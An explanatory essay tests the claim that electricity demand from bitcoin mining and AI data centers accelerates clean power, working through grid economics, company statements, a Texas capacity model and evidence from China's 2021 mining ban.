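# Will AI's demand for electricity speed up clean power? Testing the claim against the record of cryptocurrency mining

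## The claim, first from miners and now from AI developers, and how a grid meets new demand

Bitcoin mining and artificial intelligence (AI) both depend on warehouses full of computers, and both have put large new demands on electricity grids within a few years. Companies in the two industries have defended that demand in much the same way, arguing that their spending will pay for wind farms, solar farms, nuclear plants and power lines that would otherwise come later or never, and that everyone on the grid will gain. Miners began making this argument in 2021, and it can now be checked against several years of power plant records. AI developers have made it mainly since 2025, and some of the plants they point to will not run before the 2030s.

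### The miners' case

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central bank. Its miners are firms whose computers compete to earn new coins by keeping the shared record of payments. The best-known statement of their case on energy is *Bitcoin is Key to an Abundant, Clean Energy Future*, which Square, a payments company since renamed Block, released on 21 April 2021 as part of its Bitcoin Clean Energy Initiative. The investment manager ARK Invest wrote the part with the modelling.

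By Square's figures, solar power cost 3 to 4 cents a kilowatt-hour and wind 2 to 5, against roughly 5 to 7 for coal and gas, so cost no longer held clean power back. The remaining obstacles were timing and location. Solar panels produce most around midday, while households use most in the early evening, and good sites for wind and sun are often far from cities, at the end of power lines that are already full. A miner can set up anywhere with an internet connection, switch off at a moment's notice and sell its coins worldwide. Square therefore called miners an "energy buyer of last resort", a customer for power that nobody else can use at that hour or in that place.

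Square reasoned that such a customer would raise a developer's income and make more wind and solar projects profitable. The customer could also buy a new plant's output during the years the plant waits to connect to the grid. In a heat wave or a cold snap, the miners would stop, freeing their power for everyone else.

ARK put numbers on this. It held the cost of electricity constant and asked how much of a grid's demand solar panels and batteries could meet. Without mining the answer was 40 percent; with enough mining it was 99 percent. The trick is to build far more panels than demand requires, so that even a dull day yields enough, and to let miners buy the excess on bright days. Mining income pays for the extra panels. That makes the 99 percent depend on the price of bitcoin, and ARK worked it out for a system of panels, batteries and miners, not for a grid with gas and coal plants already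 standing on it. (Researchers have since put the question to a long-run model of the Texas grid.)

Square based its forecast on the more than 200 gigawatts (GW) of wind and solar projects waiting to connect to the grid in just three US regions, about double the capacity those regions already had. If miners installed machines equal to a fifth of the waiting capacity, they would add 40 GW of mining to a world total of 10 to 20 GW at the time. Square admitted that these miners would also draw ordinary grid power whenever that was profitable, so the industry would not be entirely green at first.

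Both firms had money at stake. ARK held shares in Square, as the memo's last page discloses, and Square sold bitcoin through its Cash App and owned some itself. Mining companies soon used the same language to describe particular sites. In September 2021 Lancium, a Houston firm that develops sites for energy-intensive computing, broke ground on a 325-megawatt bitcoin mining site in Fort Stockton, Texas, and advertised it as "enabling more renewable energy" (Lancium 2021).

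### The AI developers' case

AI developers have made parts of this claim in announcements, regulatory filings and sustainability pages. OpenAI (2025), the maker of ChatGPT, told the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission on 5 December 2025 that every AI facility can be a testbed that "accelerates clean, reliable baseload development" (baseload supply runs around the clock). When Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook, announced contracts with three nuclear companies on 9 January 2026, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said nuclear energy would "provide clean, reliable electricity for everyone". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in February 2026 that AI infrastructure, if done right, "can be a catalyst for the broader energy investment the country needs".

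Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run the largest cloud businesses, write more about the shared system. Amazon wrote on 12 June 2026 that a more efficient grid "can benefit every community, home, hospital, school, and business connected to it". Google promises on its page *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, which cites its June 2026 environmental report, that data centers "done right can strengthen the power grid" and make clean energy more plentiful for everyone. Smith and Nakagawa (2026) wrote for Microsoft on 9 July, in *Responsibly building the AI future*, that "AI can deliver broad societal, economic, and environmental benefits".

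The companies promise both a better grid and whatever benefits AI itself may bring people. In *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)*, a letter from Google executives, Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues (2026) expect AI's environmental benefits to "vastly outweigh its costs" if people develop it responsibly. OpenAI's *Stargate Community* (2026), a set of pledges to the towns that host its data centers, starts from the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". The two promises need separate evidence, because an AI system could do a great deal of good while running on coal, and a data center could pay for a wind farm even if its computers did nothing of value.

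Some of the same companies also report that this is not yet happening. Google says its AI construction is "currently accelerating faster than the grid is decarbonizing", and Smith and Nakagawa write that sustainability solutions "are not scaling fast enough to meet demand". These admissions deserve some weight because they run against the companies' interest, while the promises serve it. OpenAI made its statement about clean baseload in a filing that urged the Commission to connect large users faster. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025) had called for a national project to build 100 GW of new capacity a year, about twice the 51 GW that the United States added in 2024, without setting any condition on how clean the new plants should be.

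The AI argument also differs from the miners' in what the buyer offers. Square's miners would help by taking surplus power and by stopping on request. OpenAI and Anthropic promise some of that too, but the AI developers mainly offer to pay for new lines and sign long contracts for new plants. Google signed such contracts for more than 12 GW in 2025, according to Brandt (2026), in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*.

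At one site in west Texas, the claim was made first for bitcoin mining and then for AI. In December 2021 Lancium agreed with Abilene and the surrounding county on what Develop Abilene's *Taylor County and City of Abilene Announce Historic Partnership with Lancium* (2021) calls a "renewable energy powered data center campus". CoinDesk (2021) reported that the campus would focus on bitcoin mining. Lancium's chief executive said the firm had chosen the site partly for its nearby wind and solar farms. By 2024 the plan had changed, and Crusoe, which had itself started out mining bitcoin, was building an AI data center on the campus. Its chief executive told Data Center Dynamics that Abilene offered a chance to "sustainably power the future of AI". OpenAI now trains and runs its models there.

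### What miners compute, and why they chase cheap power

About every ten minutes the bitcoin network adds a new block of payments to its record. To win the right to add a block, a miner's machine combines the block's data with a trial number and runs both through a fixed mathematical function, SHA-256, whose output looks random. If the output falls below a target, the miner wins the block and collects new coins and fees. Otherwise the machine changes the trial number and tries again, more than a hundred trillion times a second on recent models. There is no shortcut, so a miner's chance of winning equals its share of all the guesses made worldwide. About every two weeks the network adjusts the target to keep the ten-minute pace, so more machines do not produce more bitcoin overall.

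Every guess uses a little electricity. The chips can do nothing but guess, a site needs few staff, and customers do not care where it is. So once a miner has bought its machines, most of its spending goes on electricity, and two miners with the same machines differ mainly in the price they pay for it.

Critics of the miners' case start from the same economics. *Is bitcoin driving a green transformation, or fueling a mirage?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) puts the worldwide mining reward at about $40 million a day. If miners together spend $30 million, the $10 million profit attracts newcomers until total costs match the reward. Cheap surplus wind power also makes room for more machines, as a higher reward would. Some of the miners with the highest costs elsewhere may then drop out, but they aren't necessarily the ones using coal. Before China banned mining in 2021, miners there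 moved to Sichuan each summer for its surplus hydropower, then returned to regions that burn coal.

### One hundred megawatts, tonight

A grid stores very little of the electricity it carries, so power plants have to match consumption from one second to the next. When consumption exceeds production, generators slow down and the frequency of the current drops below its normal value, 60 cycles a second in North America. The grid operator then orders a plant to produce more, and in an emergency it cuts customers off. In ordinary hours it calls on plants roughly in order of running cost, starting with wind and solar farms, which burn no fuel, and ending with plants that burn expensive fuel. The plant that raises its output when demand rises by one unit is the marginal plant.

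A power plant's capacity is the most it can produce at one moment, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). Its generation is what it produces over time, in megawatt-hours or terawatt-hours (TWh). A nuclear plant runs near capacity almost all year, while a good wind farm averages perhaps 40 percent of capacity and a solar farm about 25 percent. The difference matters when companies compare the power they buy with the power they use. Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports contracts for 7.9 GW of new generation in the Midwestern grid region, "more than double our current consumption". If all of that were solar, it would average about 2 GW over a year, which could well be less than Microsoft uses there.

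Suppose now that a data center or a mine drawing a steady 100 MW opens tonight on an invented grid with 2,000 MW of wind, 2,000 MW of gas and 1,500 MW of coal. Gas costs $25 a megawatt-hour to burn and coal $30. Coal emits about 1 ton of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and gas about 0.4, which is close to the real figures. Before the new user arrives, the night looks like this:

| Time | Demand (MW) | Wind | Gas | Coal | Source of the extra 100 MW | Added CO2 per hour |
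|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 p.m. | 3,600 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 600 | Coal | 100 tons |
| 1 a.m. | 2,900 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 300 | Gas | 40 tons |
| 4 a.m. | 2,400 | 1,700, with 250 more going to waste | 400 | 300 | Wind | None |

At 8 p.m. the gas plants are already running at full output, so coal is marginal. At 1 a.m. the coal plants are running as low as they can without shutting down and the gas plants have spare capacity, so gas is marginal. By 4 a.m. the wind has picked up. The gas and coal plants cannot go lower and still be ready for the morning, so the operator has to turn wind turbines down. Cutting wind or solar output that the grid cannot use is called curtailment. In that hour, the new demand is met with power that would otherwise have been wasted.

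If coal is marginal for five hours of a ten-hour night, gas for four and wind for one, the new user causes 660 tons of emissions for its 1,000 megawatt-hours. The result depends on fuel prices. If gas became more expensive than coal, gas would be the marginal plant in the evening and coal after midnight. A data center's agreement with one of the wind farms does not change the result, because that farm was already producing everything the wind allowed at 8 p.m., and coal still supplies the extra power.

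Economists call this change in how existing plants run the short-run response. The miners' case looks strongest in the 4 a.m. row, but a miner can use the wasted wind only if it is on the wind farm's side of any full transmission line. Much curtailment happens because the lines out of a windy district are full while plants elsewhere are still burning fuel, and a mine in the city doesn't reduce that curtailment. The word can also refer to cutting demand. When Anthropic writes of investing in "curtailment systems", it means equipment that cuts its own data centers' consumption at peak times.

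### The same megawatts, ten years on

Over ten years, owners also build some plants and close others. The part of that change caused by higher demand is the long-run response, and it is mostly what Square and the AI developers are talking about. Demand can produce this response through prices or through contracts. Anthropic explains that new demand "tightens the market, pushing up prices", which it counts as a harm to households and promises to offset. The same higher prices lead plant developers to expect that another plant would be profitable. The new user can also sign a contract directly with a plant developer, who can use it to get a bank loan.

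Neither route determines what kind of plant meets the new demand. Running all year, the 100 MW user consumes 876,000 megawatt-hours. If a gas plant built for the purpose supplies that electricity, emissions rise by about 350,000 tons a year compared with a future without the user. If a coal plant that was about to close stays open instead, they rise by 876,000 tons. A 250 MW wind farm that averages 40 percent of its capacity would produce as much over a year as the user consumes. Other plants would supply the user in calm hours, and the farm's excess would let other plants cut back in windy hours. The net effect on emissions would be near zero if the plants cutting back were as dirty as the ones filling in.

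The grid ends up cleaner than it would have been only if the user brings about more clean power than it consumes. Suppose its money leads to a 600 MW wind farm that nobody would otherwise have built. After the user takes its share, about 1.2 million megawatt-hours a year are left over, and if they replace gas power, they avoid about 490,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year.

Square's forecast passes this test on paper. Its 200 GW of wind and solar, running at perhaps 30 percent of capacity, would produce an average of 60 GW, and 40 GW of mining would leave a third of that for others even if the miners never switched off. The doubt is whether miners would be the reason those projects went ahead. Developers file many speculative applications to connect to the grid. Many of these projects are never built, whoever offers to buy the power, and others would be built without any miner.

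The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* also warns that miners may crowd out better uses of surplus power. Owners of batteries and of new lines to cities make money by buying power when it is cheap, so if miners bid up the price in those hours, there is less reason to build either. The *Bulletin* compares California, which has almost no mining, with Texas, where mining took off in 2021. The two states had similar battery capacity relative to renewables at the end of 2020, and by December 2024 California had nearly three times as much. This evidence is suggestive at best, since California also ordered its utilities to buy storage and Texas did not.

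### Waiting to connect

The long run can take years to arrive. A developer who wants to connect a plant to the grid joins an interconnection queue, where projects wait while engineers study how each plant would affect nearby lines and who should pay for upgrades. Amazon says projects that could be running within 18 months can wait up to five years. Microsoft says new long-distance lines can take more than 7 to 10 years. In the same document, Microsoft cites an International Energy Agency forecast that US data centers' electricity use will rise from 200 to 640 TWh a year by 2035. That increase equals a constant demand of about 50 GW, or 500 times that of the 100 MW user.

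The ten-year picture doesn't show the extra emissions caused by delay. If the 100 MW user connects in two years and its 600 MW wind farm in five, existing plants would supply the user for three years. If the mix from that one night held all year, those plants would emit about 1.7 million extra tons over that period, which the wind farm would then need about three and a half years to offset.

Square's proposal avoids this gap. A miner that sets up at a wind farm before the grid line is built runs behind the meter, using power generated on site instead of drawing it from the public grid. Its demand therefore doesn't make coal or gas plants elsewhere burn more fuel. But the wind farm can't replace any coal or gas power until the line is ready, and by then the miner may prefer to keep the electricity.

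However, behind-the-meter supply is not necessarily clean. Crusoe says its Abilene site draws mainly on the Texas grid, with its growing supply of renewable energy. It has also installed gas turbines there with an initial capacity of 360 MW, according to permit documents examined by Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects. Construction took 13 months.

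## Four different things the claim can mean

Square's forecast was about the capacity of wind and solar projects, while ARK's jump from 40 to 99 percent was about the share of demand that clean power could meet. OpenAI writes about building plants sooner, and Google's executives about environmental benefits that outweigh the costs. These are different quantities, and a new industry could improve one of them while making another worse. At least four claims need separating:

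1. Developers build more clean capacity.
2. Clean plants produce a larger share of all electricity.
3. Total emissions fall, or rise by less than they would have.
4. Clean technology gets cheaper for everyone, because larger orders give manufacturers more practice.

### Compared with what?

Each claim compares the actual world with a counterfactual, a world nobody can observe in which the new demand never appeared or the company never signed its contract. A wind farm that opens beside a data center proves little by itself, because its developer might have built it anyway.

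For capacity, the counterfactual is the wind farms, solar farms and reactors that the same grid would have had in the same year. For the clean share, it is the electricity mix that grid would have produced. For emissions, two counterfactuals are in use. One is the grid without the new user, and the other is the grid with the same user behaving worse, for instance by refusing to switch off at peak times. A company can do well by the second comparison while the grid's emissions go up. For the cost of technology, the counterfactual is worldwide, because it depends on how many panels or turbines factories would have made without this buyer.

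If gas is the only fossil fuel and no clean power is wasted, a new user's effect on clean capacity, clean share and emissions depends on x, the clean generation it brings about for each megawatt-hour it consumes. Clean capacity grows if x is above zero, the clean share rises only if x is above the grid's existing clean share, and emissions fall only if x is above 1. On a grid that is 60 percent clean, a data center with an x of 0.5 leads to new solar farms but lowers the clean share and raises emissions. With an x of 0.8, both the clean share and emissions rise.

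Emissions can also fall without any new clean capacity. If money from a 100 MW user gets a 200 MW gas plant built, and half of that plant's output replaces coal power, emissions drop by about 20 tons an hour.

Some defenders of mining object to any comparison with a counterfactual. *Can Bitcoin Stop Climate Change?*, a literature review by Ibañez and Freier (2023), describes two ways of assigning emissions. Marginal accounting assigns a new user the emissions of whatever plants ran because it arrived. Attributional accounting treats old and new users alike and assigns each the grid's average mix, or the mix it has bought certificates for. Ibañez and Freier argue that critics who won't let a miner claim the average mix of a green region shouldn't use regional averages to estimate miners' footprints either. That is a fair complaint about many published estimates. But an average mix can't show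 whether demand speeds up clean power, because it describes the grid as it is and doesn't compare it with the grid as it would have been without that demand.

### Texas with and without miners

*Can Bitcoin Mining Increase Renewable Electricity Capacity?* (Bruno, Weber and Yates, 2022) tests the miners' argument in a long-run model of the Texas grid. Texas suits this test because it has plenty of wind and sun and exchanges little power with other states.

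The model has four kinds of plant: solar farms; onshore wind farms; combined-cycle gas plants, which are efficient and run for much of the year; and gas peakers, which are cheap to build and expensive to run. Annual costs per megawatt of capacity range from $54,741 for a peaker to $99,452 for wind. Wind and solar cost nothing more to run. Per megawatt-hour, combined-cycle plants cost $26.68 to run and emit 0.338 tons of carbon dioxide, while peakers cost $44.13 and emit 0.526 tons.

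An imaginary planner makes two rounds of decisions. In the first, the planner chooses the capacity Kᵢ of each kind of plant without knowing the weather. Then, for each of the year's 8,760 hours, the weather determines the fraction fᵢₜ of capacity that can run, and the planner decides what each plant produces (qᵢₜ), what miners consume (Mₜ) and what everyone else consumes (Qₜ). No plant can produce more than the weather allows, so qᵢₜ ≤ fᵢₜKᵢ, and production has to equal consumption, so Mₜ + Qₜ = Σᵢ qᵢₜ. The planner makes this sum as large as possible:

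Σₜ E[Wₜ(Mₜ) + Uₜ(Qₜ) − Σᵢ cᵢqᵢₜ] − Σᵢ rᵢKᵢ

W is the dollar value of electricity to miners, U is its dollar value to everyone else, c is the running cost, r is the annual cost of capacity, and E is an average over the possible weather. No such planner exists, but a competitive market should in theory end up with the same plants, because developers keep adding each kind of plant until the next one would only just break even. The later journal version, Bruno, Weber and Yates (2023), solves for that break-even point directly and has the same main results.

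Bruno and colleagues based the weather on Texas wind and solar output from 2016 to 2020. Each hour of the day in each month has nine possible combinations of wind and sun, so the planner has to build for hours with little wind or sun as well as typical ones.

To estimate miners' demand, they compared miners' electricity use with local electricity prices in nine countries, quarter by quarter. Because mining can itself push prices up, they used each country's gas price to isolate price differences that miners had not caused. Miners used less where power cost more, but the effect was weak and, with 59 observations, not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimated demand line reaches zero at about $430 a megawatt-hour. As a check, they calculated the electricity price above which the newest machine would no longer earn enough to cover its power bill. That price was $155 a megawatt-hour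 at the preceding year's lowest bitcoin price ($17,602) and $607 at its highest ($68,990). These figures imply that miners run through nearly every hour of the year unless they are made to stop.

Bruno and colleagues then compared three cases: no mining, mining, and mining that the grid operator can cut. In the last case, whenever wind and solar produce less than expected for the hour, the miners reduce their consumption by exactly the shortfall.

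| | Solar (GW) | Wind (GW) | Combined-cycle gas (GW) | Gas peakers (GW) | Clean share of generation | CO2 (million metric tons a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mining | 48.68 | 34.24 | 27.47 | 5.62 | 0.61 | 46.43 |
| Mining | 58.39 | 75.39 | 42.60 | 0 | 0.63 | 75.07 |
| Mining that stops when wind and solar fall short | 58.48 | 82.92 | 29.42 | 0 | 0.74 | 48.67 |

The miners are right about capacity by a wide margin. Wind more than doubles, solar grows by a fifth, and Texas gains 51 GW of clean plants that it would not otherwise have had. The clean share also rises, though only by two percentage points. But emissions are about 60 percent higher than without mining, an increase of 29 million tons a year. Bruno and colleagues write at one point that emissions "increase by around 1.6 times", which is easy to misread as a rise of 160 percent but means that they reach 1.6 times their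 level without mining.

Emissions rise because miners also run in calm, dark hours, when combined-cycle gas plants supply them. The emissions and clean shares in the table imply that miners consume roughly 250 TWh a year and that extra wind and solar generation matches about two thirds of it. So x is about 0.66, just above the 0.61 that Texas started with and far below 1.

With miners that stop on request, x is roughly 0.96. Total gas capacity is lower than in a Texas without mining, and emissions are only 5 percent higher. This row also shows how much the result depends on the counterfactual. The grid's emissions are 35 percent lower than with miners who never stop, and a mining company could truthfully advertise that cut even though emissions are slightly higher than with no mining.

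### What the Texas result rests on

The biggest simplification is the assumption that all the world's bitcoin mining happens in Texas, which Bruno and colleagues defend because miners can move wherever power is cheap. The 250 TWh also looks too high even for the whole world, since the White House range that Ibañez and Freier cite is 72 to 185 TWh a year. When Bruno and colleagues reduced demand to the US share of mining, wind grew by about 11 GW instead of 41, and with only the Texas share it grew by about 2 GW, though the direction of the results stayed the same. The more realistic reading is that mining on the scale Texas had at the time leads to a couple of gigawatts of wind and some extra gas generation.

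Placing the miners in Texas also removes them from somewhere else, and the model leaves out the effects there. If they left a grid that runs mostly on coal, world emissions could fall while Texas emissions rose.

The model has no coal plants either, which seems reasonable for the far future, since hardly anyone is likely to build a new one in the United States. But coal and nuclear made up about 15 percent of Texas capacity when Bruno and colleagues wrote, and a large new user could keep an old coal plant open over the next decade, so the emissions rise in the table is probably too low for that period.

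Miners could fairly object to a different feature of the model. Its Texas without mining already has every profitable wind and solar farm, 83 GW in all, including far more solar than the state really had. There is no queue, and every plant can reach every customer, so a miner who helps a developer through the years of waiting for a power line makes no difference in the model. That help could be valuable. Anthropocene's *Wind and solar projects struggle financially in early phases* (2023) describes a study in which US wind and solar installations earn millions of dollars from mining in their early stages. The model is therefore a poor test of whether mining makes clean power arrive sooner, though a better one of how the grid eventually turns out.

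The 2023 version added batteries, which the 2022 version lacked. Emissions were 30.15 million tons without mining, 51.52 with it, and 33.01 with miners that stop on request. Mining again raises emissions by more than half, and flexibility again removes most of the increase. But batteries alone, with no miners, cut emissions by about a third, from 46.43 to 30.15 million tons. Flexible miners also reduce the battery capacity that investors want to build, from 32.5 to 21.7 gigawatt-hours. Bruno and colleagues conclude that batteries and flexible miners are substitutes, so a grid with more of one needs less of the other.

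Even the growth in capacity depends on how cheap wind and solar are. Bruno and colleagues set the costs of both 25 percent below the standard estimate to represent subsidies. *Electrification in the Long Run* (Holland, Mansur and Yates, 2024) used the parent version of the same model to study electric cars in 13 US regions. At standard costs, cars that charged evenly around the clock added about 0.34 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, the rate of a combined-cycle gas plant. A mine or data center that never stops draws power in much the same pattern, so without the cheaper wind, most of its power could come from gas.

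The most doubtful assumption is that miners always comply. In the data Bruno and colleagues used, power cost more than $155 a megawatt-hour in only 1.6 percent of hours, about 140 hours a year. Miners have their own reasons to stop in hours like those, and in Texas they sometimes do. But the flexible case requires them to cut back whenever wind and solar output falls short, including hours when power costs $27 and mining earns at least $155. Each megawatt-hour they give up then costs them at least $128, and the model includes no payment for this loss. Bruno and colleagues acknowledge that very high bitcoin prices could make miners unwilling to shut off. On these numbers, even fairly low bitcoin prices would. The 5 percent rise is best read as what a strict rule or a generous payment could achieve, and the 60 percent rise as the outcome if miners follow their own interest.

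### Models in which emissions fall

In some models, extra demand does make a grid cleaner, usually because of timing. Holland and colleagues prove that this can happen with two periods and two kinds of plant. To illustrate their argument with invented numbers, suppose demand is 100 MW in the quiet half of the day and 150 MW in the busy half, and a clean plant produces the same amount in both. Costs lead developers to build 100 MW of clean plants, and gas supplies the other 50 MW in the busy half. Now add a user that draws 20 MW in the quiet half only. Developers build another 20 MW of clean plants to serve it. Those plants also run in the busy half, cutting gas from 50 MW to 30 MW, so emissions fall even though total consumption rises.

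If the new user draws its 20 MW all day, developers still build the extra clean plants, but the user takes everything they produce and gas generation stays at 50 MW. A user that runs only in the busy half gets all its power from gas.

New demand can even reduce clean capacity. When people use more power late in the evening, developers add gas plants to supply it, and those plants also run during the day, reducing sales from solar farms. Holland and colleagues found this effect in six of the 13 regions, including Texas. In those regions, gas generation rose by more than the extra evening demand, and solar generation fell. Nationally, a switch to electric cars that charge mostly at night raised power-sector emissions by 23 percent at standard costs. With cheaper wind and solar, and charging timed to minimize emissions, the same switch cut them by 132 million tons.

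The most favorable theory of mining comes from *Bitcoin Mining for Carbon Emission Reduction* (2024), an unfinished draft. In its model, one company supplies all the power. It decides how much renewable capacity to build and burns fuel whenever that capacity falls short of demand. A regulator decides how much power the miners use. When wind and sun are plentiful, miners use whatever clean power is left over. When wind and sun are scarce, miners use a fixed extra amount, which the company must burn fuel to supply. This extra demand makes shortages more expensive for the company, so it builds more wind or solar to protect itself.

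The theory depends on the assumption that the regulator controls mining. A company free to choose would set mining to zero to keep its costs down, and according to the draft, charging miners the market rate "would not have the desirable effect". Real miners in Texas respond to market prices and to payments, so the theory describes a policy that does not yet exist there.

The draft's worked example doesn't produce the promised fall in emissions. In it, household demand is equally likely to take any value between zero and a maximum, and so is the output of each unit of renewable capacity. If both maximums are 1, fuel costs $1 a unit and renewable capacity costs a third of a dollar a unit, then without miners the company builds 0.5 units of capacity and burns 0.29 units of fuel on average. With the amount of mining that the draft presents as best for emissions, the company builds a full unit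 and burns 0.33 units of fuel, 14 percent more. At other costs and with other amounts of mining, emissions are still never lower than they are without miners. A different pattern of demand can produce a fall, so the mechanism is possible. If wind were constant and households wanted either nothing or one unit, a large enough penalty could tip the company from building no wind to building enough for everyone.

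Other favorable studies measure something narrower, such as private profit. *Not All Doom and Gloom* (Fridgen, Körner and colleagues, 2021) calculates what a renewable plant is worth to an investor when a data center stands beside it. The combined site was worth more than the plant alone, whether the computers trained machine-learning models on rented cloud servers or mined bitcoin. That value includes the data center's earnings, so the plant itself could be worth no more than before. The data center may also buy power from the grid, which can be generated from gas. The paper suggests that the higher value may lead to more investment in renewable plants, but that link needs evidence.

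Shan and Sun (2019), in *Bitcoin Mining to Reduce the Renewable Curtailment*, simulated miners in California who buy power that the grid would otherwise waste. The miners could have used between 51 and 80 percent of that power in 2018 and earned $5.6 million to $48.1 million. Using more of the wasted power takes more machines, each running for fewer hours, which leaves the owner more exposed to the bitcoin price. The favorable result depends on miners accepting idle machines, which few owners would do if they could also buy ordinary grid power. The result also concerns better use of existing plants, and only indirectly the building of new ones.

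Lancium, the developer of the Abilene campus, sponsored its own study. According to PR Newswire's *Flexible Data Centers Can Reduce Grid Carbon Emissions in Texas*, the researcher Joshua Rhodes studied 5 GW of flexible data centers in Texas by 2030 and concluded that they would lead to more wind and solar. Flexibility matters here as much as in the work of Bruno and colleagues, and Lancium was selling sites for flexible computing. Knittel, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also modeled 2030 and found that flexible data centers bring large savings in both cost and emissions in Texas, though the two do not always go together. He compares data centers that can shift their work to other hours with data centers that cannot. His result supports the claim that emissions rise by less than they would have without that flexibility, but it does not show whether they rise.

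### Cheaper technology for everyone

None of this tests the claim that larger orders make clean technology cheaper. Bruno and colleagues mention this possible benefit but state that they did not evaluate it, and Holland and colleagues also leave it out. In both models, the cost of a wind turbine does not depend on how many have already been bought worldwide.

Economists usually summarize learning by doing as a learning rate, the percentage by which a product's cost falls each time the total number ever made doubles. For solar panels the rate has been around 20 percent over several decades, which gives a rough idea of what one new source of demand can do. In the Texas model, mining brings about an extra 9.7 GW of solar. Adding that to a world total of 2,000 GW, a level already passed, would lower costs by about 0.16 percent. That is tiny, but every later buyer in the world benefits, and together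 they save about $160 million for each $100 billion they spend. The extra panels themselves would cost about $8.5 billion at the prices Holland and colleagues use.

The same order would matter far more for a technology with little history. If a company has built two reactors of a new design, a customer who orders two more doubles its experience. AI developers therefore have a stronger case than miners, because some AI developers, including Meta, are signing contracts with nuclear companies, while Square's forecast was about ordinary wind and solar farms. The claim could even be true in this sense if a company added no clean capacity for now, because it paid for a first reactor instead of a wind farm that would have produced as much. But experience does not always lower costs. Reactors in the United States and France became more expensive as the two countries built more of them.

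Learning rates probably overstate how much any buyer lowers prices. Sales rise partly because prices have fallen for other reasons, such as research or cheaper materials, but the usual calculation treats the whole price drop as an effect of sales. A very large order can also raise prices for a while if factories and installers are already busy.

If costs fell a long way, the effect on emissions could be large. Holland and colleagues found that making wind and solar 25 percent cheaper cut long-run US power-sector emissions from 1,104 to 895 million tons a year. But they prove that cheaper renewables can raise emissions if they drive out nuclear plants and gas plants supply the power when there is no wind or sun.

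## Which power plants ran more when mining arrived

Bruno and colleagues calculated what Texas would build for miners once the grid had fully adjusted to them. To find out which plants miners actually relied on, researchers need an event that moves a lot of mining at once, such as China's 2021 ban on mining.

### China's ban

Before 2021, more than half of the world's bitcoin mining took place in China, and nearly 90 percent of China's share was in four provinces. Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia rely heavily on coal, while Sichuan and Yunnan have large hydroelectric dams. On 21 May 2021 a committee of the State Council, China's highest administrative body, announced a crackdown on mining. By 18 June all four provinces had ordered miners to shut down or told power companies to cut them off. The measured computing power of miners in China fell to zero in July and August, although some miners resumed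 in secret later that year.

George, Han and Salvo (2026), in *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries*, treat the ban as a natural experiment, an event that changes conditions in some places but not others. They use monthly electricity records for 31 provinces from January 2018 to July 2023. Because electricity use across China was also changing for other reasons, they use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the other provinces from the change in the mining provinces over the same months. Suppose, with invented figures, that monthly consumption rose by 2,000 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in a typical province without mining and by only 830 GWh in a typical mining province. If both would otherwise have grown equally, the ban cut monthly consumption there by 1,170 GWh.

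In practice, they estimate an equation:

Yᵢₜ = β(Miningᵢ × Afterₜ) + αᵢ + αₜ + controls + errorᵢₜ

Y is consumption or generation in province i in month t. The term in brackets equals 1 for the four mining provinces from May 2021 onward and 0 otherwise, so β is the effect of the ban. The αᵢ terms remove lasting and seasonal differences between provinces, and the αₜ terms remove anything that affected every province in the same month, such as a change in the bitcoin price. The controls cover weather and a steady trend for each province.

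The estimates, in GWh a month, are:

| | Consumption | Fossil generation | Hydro | Wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia | −2,867 | −1,796 | +2 | +428 | −91 |
| Xinjiang | −444 | −1,014 | +352 | −237 | +95 |
| Sichuan | +354 | −110 | +1,854 | −188 | −52 |
| Yunnan | −1,738 | −903 | +2,305 | −282 | −38 |
| Average of the four | −1,170 | −953 | +1,131 | −70 | −22 |

Electricity consumption fell by about 5 percent on average, or 56 TWh in total across four provinces over twelve months. That is believable for an industry that used between 72 and 185 TWh a year worldwide and had more than half its machines in China. The drop in fossil generation equaled 81 percent of the drop in consumption, while average wind and solar output barely changed.

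The method depends on parallel trends, the assumption that mining and non-mining provinces would have changed by the same amount without the ban. Nobody can test this directly, but George and colleagues checked whether the two groups moved together beforehand by estimating the gap between them in each of the twelve months before the ban. They found no drift. They also built a weighted mix of the other provinces whose earlier path matched that of the mining provinces more closely. Relative to that mix, consumption fell by 1,039 GWh and fossil generation by 933 GWh, though the fossil estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

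Other events in 2021 could also have reduced fossil generation. Lockdowns were no stricter in the mining provinces than elsewhere, and controlling for them changed little. In June the government warned nine provinces, including Xinjiang and Yunnan, that they were missing their energy targets. When George and colleagues controlled for both the warnings and the lockdowns, the estimated fall in fossil generation shrank only from 953 to 863 GWh.

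New hydropower is the harder problem, because two very large dams, Baihetan (16 GW) and Wudongde (10 GW), opened in Sichuan and Yunnan in June 2021, just as the ban took hold. Their output could have replaced coal even if miners had stayed, so the fall in Yunnan's fossil generation is hard to interpret. Controlling for each province's hydropower capacity made the average fall in fossil generation slightly larger, at 1,125 GWh. Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang provide more convincing evidence, because their hydropower capacity hardly changed. Their combined consumption fell by 3,311 GWh and their fossil generation by 2,810 GWh, or 85 percent as much. Little can be learned from Sichuan, because consumption there did not fall. Its government enforced the ban less strictly at first, and miners may have hidden beside small dams that were not connected to the main grid.

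Coal plants can supply miners even in a province full of dams. *Why hydro-dominated grids can have surprisingly high marginal emissions rates*, by WattTime, a nonprofit that models how power plants respond to demand, explains that extra demand usually doesn't make dams produce more over time. A reservoir receives a certain amount of water each year. If a miner uses some of it tonight, less is left for next month, and a coal plant somewhere makes up the difference. Miners use otherwise wasted power only when a dam is so full that it has to spill water.

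After the ban, each mining province also sent about 1,679 GWh more electricity a month to other provinces, though the new dams account for part of the increase. Some of this electricity probably replaced coal power there. Those provinces are the comparison group, so any such fall in their coal use makes the measured effect of the ban too small.

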